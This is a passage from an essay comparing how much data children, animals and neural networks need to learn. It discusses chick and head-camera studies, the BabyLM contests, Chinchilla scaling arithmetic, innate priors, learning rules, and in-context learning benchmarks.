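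Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what a virtual chick would see as it moved around. For each of four rearing conditions, they collected 80,000 small images at ten a second, which is just over two hours of visual experience. They used these images to train vision transformers, networks with few built-in assumptions about space. Without labels, the networks learned to represent images from the same 300 milliseconds as similar and other images as different.

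For the test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects using the network's representations. It learned from 11 ranges of angles and had to recognise the objects in a twelfth. The networks matched or beat the chicks, but did worse when trained on only 10,000 or 1,250 images.

For this one ability, the result supports the conclusion of the sensory-data argument, because a standard network given views similar to the chicks' learned what they learned. But the classifier was trained on labelled pictures of both objects, while the chicks had seen only one and had no labels. A version without labels still scored above chance. The amount of data wasn't matched either. The networks went through their images 100 times, and Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal processes about 430,000 images in its first day.

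By that estimate, a chick takes in about 3 million images in a week, nearly all of the same shape in the same bare box. The network learned successfully from 80,000. So the experiment suggests that the two learners are similar, but not that either needs an enormous amount of data.

In a 2024 follow-up, the same group reported that networks using time as a teaching signal also tended to succeed and fail at the same viewing angles as the chicks.

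### Sixty hours from a child's head camera

Vong and colleagues (2024) similarly trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which covers about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. The network learned to match frames of the video with what people were saying at that moment. When given a word such as "ball", it chose the right picture out of four about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

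The network had no built-in knowledge of words or objects, so its success shows that some word meanings can be learned from a small sample of what a child sees and hears. But the main test covered only 22 words and used frames from the same child's video. Accuracy fell to about 35 per cent when the test used pictures of objects on a plain background. An average sighted child of 25 months says about 300 words and recognises the things those words name in unfamiliar places.

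*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists the chick and head-camera studies among narrow comparisons in which networks seem to learn roughly as efficiently as people or animals. Gwern finds this puzzling because the same kinds of network need so much data to become generally capable.

### Language from 100 million words

The BabyLM contests apply the same idea to language. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered 100 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models in the first contest outscored Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words.

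The tests were too narrow to show that the gap has closed. In many, the model only had to pick the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones. Others required it to answer questions or draw conclusions from a text, and for these the organisers let entrants train on extra examples of each task. Mueller and colleagues explain that the organisers' own baseline models had often done no better than chance without this help. A 13-year-old, by contrast, can usually do a new kind of exercise after hearing the instructions.

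The models also read their text many times, because the rules didn't count repeated readings. In the second contest, Mueller and colleagues found that average scores rose strongly with the amount of computing used in training. Computing can evidently replace some data, though a child can't hear everything again. Warstadt and colleagues note that the brain does replay some memories. For the third contest, in 2025, the organisers limited how many times a model could read the text.

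The second contest also tested whether images help models learn language. The organisers supplied 2.9 million images with captions, and entrants could add as many images as they liked. No entry beat the baseline models in this track, so nobody found a way to turn a large supply of images into a clear gain. The baselines had also trained on images, so the result doesn't show that images are useless for learning language. Gwern adds that training on several kinds of data at once has done little to change how fast models improve with scale. Captioned photographs are a poor imitation of a child's continuous view, so this is only weak evidence about what sight does for a child.

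### What one family's talk can teach

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on the speech recorded around individual children. Twenty English-speaking families made the recordings with head cameras when their children were between 6 and 36 months old. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens per family and totalled 2.8 million. The table gives results for one of the models, a small version of GPT-2. In every test except word similarity, the model chooses between two options, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

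| Test | Average single family | All 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| Similarity of word meanings (correlation with people's judgments) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Passing properties from a category to its members | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Everyday world knowledge | 50.2% | 50.1% |

The models learned some grammar and almost nothing about the world. They had far less language than a child, so this result doesn't show that the missing knowledge comes from sensory experience. The average family's transcript has 142,000 tokens, or about four days of speech in a talkative home by Frank's estimate. The results suggest that models can start to learn grammar from very little text, but that knowledge of the world requires more text, another source, or a better learner.

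The content of the data mattered as well as its amount. Some families' speech produced better models than expected from the number of words, and the differences were related to the distribution of words and to how the adults and children took turns. Words that the models found easier to predict also tended to be ones that children learn earlier. Some of the same features may therefore make speech easy for both models and children to learn from, though both results could just reflect which words are common.

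### Children who gain sight late

Experiments on neural networks can also help explain why people who miss early sensory data have lasting difficulties. A newborn sees a blurred world with little colour. Children born with dense cataracts that are removed years later mostly skip this stage, because their eyes have matured in the meantime.

Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *From Degraded Inputs to Robust Sensory Cognition*, report that children who gain sight late have many intact visual abilities but particular trouble with generalising and with combining information over a wide area. Deep networks trained without degraded images can develop the same weaknesses. Networks that start with degraded images and move on to clear ones generalise better. In a related 2024 study by the group, children who had gained sight late recognised coloured pictures well but did much worse when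 the colour was removed, while other children did almost as well without it. Networks that started with grey images could recognise both kinds of picture.

If this explanation is right, a child benefits from receiving less visual information at first, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the total amount matters. But the network experiments show only that a lack of early blur could cause these weaknesses. Another possible cause is that other senses take over parts of the visual cortex during years of blindness.

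People who gain sight late also show how fast a person can learn from new sensory data. In 2011, Held and colleagues tested five children and teenagers within about two days of surgery. The patients could match shapes by sight alone or by touch alone, but were close to guessing when they had to feel a shape and then pick it out by sight. Some did much better when retested, in one case only days later. They had missed years of visual data but needed very little of it to link the two senses. Their years of touch probably helped, so the result is evidence both that earlier learning helps and that the brain learns efficiently.

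### Is the brain efficient because it is large?

Larger language models need less data to reach a given level of performance. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, while Patel estimates that the leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Perhaps a model as large as a brain would learn as efficiently as a person.

One can check this with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla law after the model its authors trained:

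```
L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β
```

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The fitted exponents α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28.

Computing cost is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model divides a fixed budget between the two so that the loss is as low as possible. At that point, making the model 1 per cent larger and the data 1 per cent smaller changes nothing, which means that:

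```
α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β
A/N^α     = (0.28/0.34) × B/D^β ≈ 0.82 × B/D^β
```

The two terms that training can reduce therefore add up to 1.82 × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the term A/N^α disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the loss, so a smaller amount of data, D′, is enough:

```
B/D′^β = 1.82 × B/D^β
D/D′   = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5
```

Even an infinitely large model would thus need more than a tenth of the data. Increasing a model from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would cut the data it needs only about 4.5-fold. By Patel's figures, language models receive at least 50,000 times as much language as a person does, so unlimited size would still leave a gap of about 6,000-fold. This result does not depend on how many parameters correspond to a synapse.

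The conclusion depends little on the exact constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, reduce the saving to 7.1-fold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the central finding of this work is that the two exponents are about equal. If both equal β, the saving is 2^(1/β). A 100,000-fold saving would require a β of about 0.06, far below either estimate.

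A more serious objection is that many models aren't compute-optimal. Developers often train a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal for its size, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, unlimited size would reduce the data needed about 55-fold with the original constants and 166-fold with the corrected ones. Those reductions are much larger than 8.5-fold but still leave a gap of around a thousandfold or more.

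The formula may also be unreliable for amounts of data as small as a child's, because the original runs used at least 5 billion tokens, 50 times what a child hears. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula predicts the loss of larger models poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the difference in computing grows. An alternative formula in *Skaling* (2026) mostly extrapolates better. The Chinchilla law also assumes that a model reads its data once, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) finds that about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text. If that saving multiplied with the saving from model size, the total would be about 34-fold.

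Finally, Gwern points out that even small language models seem to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far more capable. A person could therefore have a high loss on next-token prediction and still reason well, in which case the formula would be of little use for estimating how much data a person needs.

Gwern thinks size may explain human efficiency if it is combined with a different way of training. He proposes that the brain resembles an enormous network that takes very large learning steps on a small and varied set of data, and so finds general rules instead of memorising. He rates this as unlikely, and nobody has tested it at scale. As far as the formula holds, the calculation rules out matching human efficiency simply by making current models bigger. It can't rule out Gwern's proposal, because its constants describe networks trained in the usual way.

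### What people bring to a new game

Priors are a more promising explanation. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game, then changed its appearance but not its rules. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made ladders look different from one another, or rotated the game by 90 degrees. Most of these changes slowed people down. When they masked the main object cues together, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and players moved almost at random.

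A learning program was hardly affected when the game's objects were made unrecognizable, because it had started with no prior knowledge, such as that spikes are dangerous or that keys open doors. Much of people's speed at the normal game therefore came from what they already knew. Even in the hardest version, people still knew that objects persist and that pressing a key on the keyboard makes something happen.

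The experiment can't show where that knowledge came from. Some of it must come from experience, as a defender of the sensory-data argument would say, because nobody is born knowing about keys, but other expectations may be innate.

Even a small genome has room for useful biases, and the chick experiments include a compact example. Convolutional networks check for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, a rule that a programmer can write in a few lines. With the same training images, they outscored the main type of vision transformer by 7.3 percentage points. This advantage is modest, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce better rules of this kind. Patel suggests that evolution mainly produced good goals for learning, such as what to pay attention to and what to find rewarding.

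### A better learning rule

The brain might also learn more from each experience than current training methods do. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts the parameter to reduce it. Gwern notes that since 1949 researchers have proposed alternatives that a brain could plausibly use, and that all of them perform worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. This is evidence that backpropagation is hard to improve on, but if nobody has found the rule the brain uses, we don't know how efficient that rule is.

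Better use of the same experience can make a large difference. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that Wang and colleagues described in 2024, learns to predict what its actions will do and plans with those predictions. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on 15. It failed at some games that require long exploration, such as *Private Eye*, where it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

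The program needs little play because it computes a great deal between moves. People may do something similar when they imagine the consequences of an action. But nobody has yet shown that this method lets a machine acquire language, or a broad understanding of the world, from the amount of data a child receives.

### Choosing one's own data

Unlike children, most networks receive their data in an order someone else chose. In theory, a learner that chooses the most informative example each time can learn exponentially faster. Gwern accepts that this could explain the entire gap between children and networks, but he doubts that children choose so well. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and as a child he spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he liked the sound.

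His examples show that children don't always choose efficiently, but being able to choose may still help them. A child may gain more from asking ten good questions a day than they lose by rewatching a video.

Experiments on machines have so far given this explanation little support. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) had a small model summarise a passage for a second model, which had to answer a question using only that summary. The first model received a reward when the answer was good, much as a child succeeds when an adult understands what the child says, but its grammar did not improve. When the researchers penalised long summaries, it began to leave out words such as "the" and its grammatical judgments got worse. The study was a proof of concept with a single exchange per passage, and the model did not choose what to learn about, only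 what to say.

Many entrants in the first BabyLM contest tried a curriculum, moving from simple text to harder text, but most gained little or nothing. But a fixed curriculum can't respond to what a learner has failed to understand, as a parent or a curious child can, so these results don't show whether fitting the material to the learner helps. The normal test scores of people who cannot move don't show this either, because they still choose where to look.

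### Learning new tasks after training

It may be fairer to compare an adult with a model that has finished its main training, since both have already learned a lot. Such a model can often learn a new task from examples or instructions in its input, without any change to its parameters. In a 2023 test, models had to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book and little else. The best model did worse than a person who had studied the same materials, but the following year Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro had roughly matched that person.

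ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of the same ability. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent.

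A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The harness controls how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input, and the model can't learn from what is left out.

A model that does well at such a game, or translates a language from a grammar book, has learned something new from little experience. Under Chollet's definition, the data it needed beforehand still counts against its intelligence, just as a person's childhood experience counts against theirs.

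Patel argued in June 2026 that models still learn inefficiently after their main training. He writes that developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, and that a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. He doesn't measure how much of this practice is necessary, and a developer who will sell a skill to millions of customers has good reason to buy more examples than the model needs.

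The two kinds of learning also differ in how long they last. A person who works out a new game usually still knows how to play it the next week, but a model that learns the rules from its input loses them when the session ends, unless someone saves its notes or trains it further. Patel describes this further training as very demanding.
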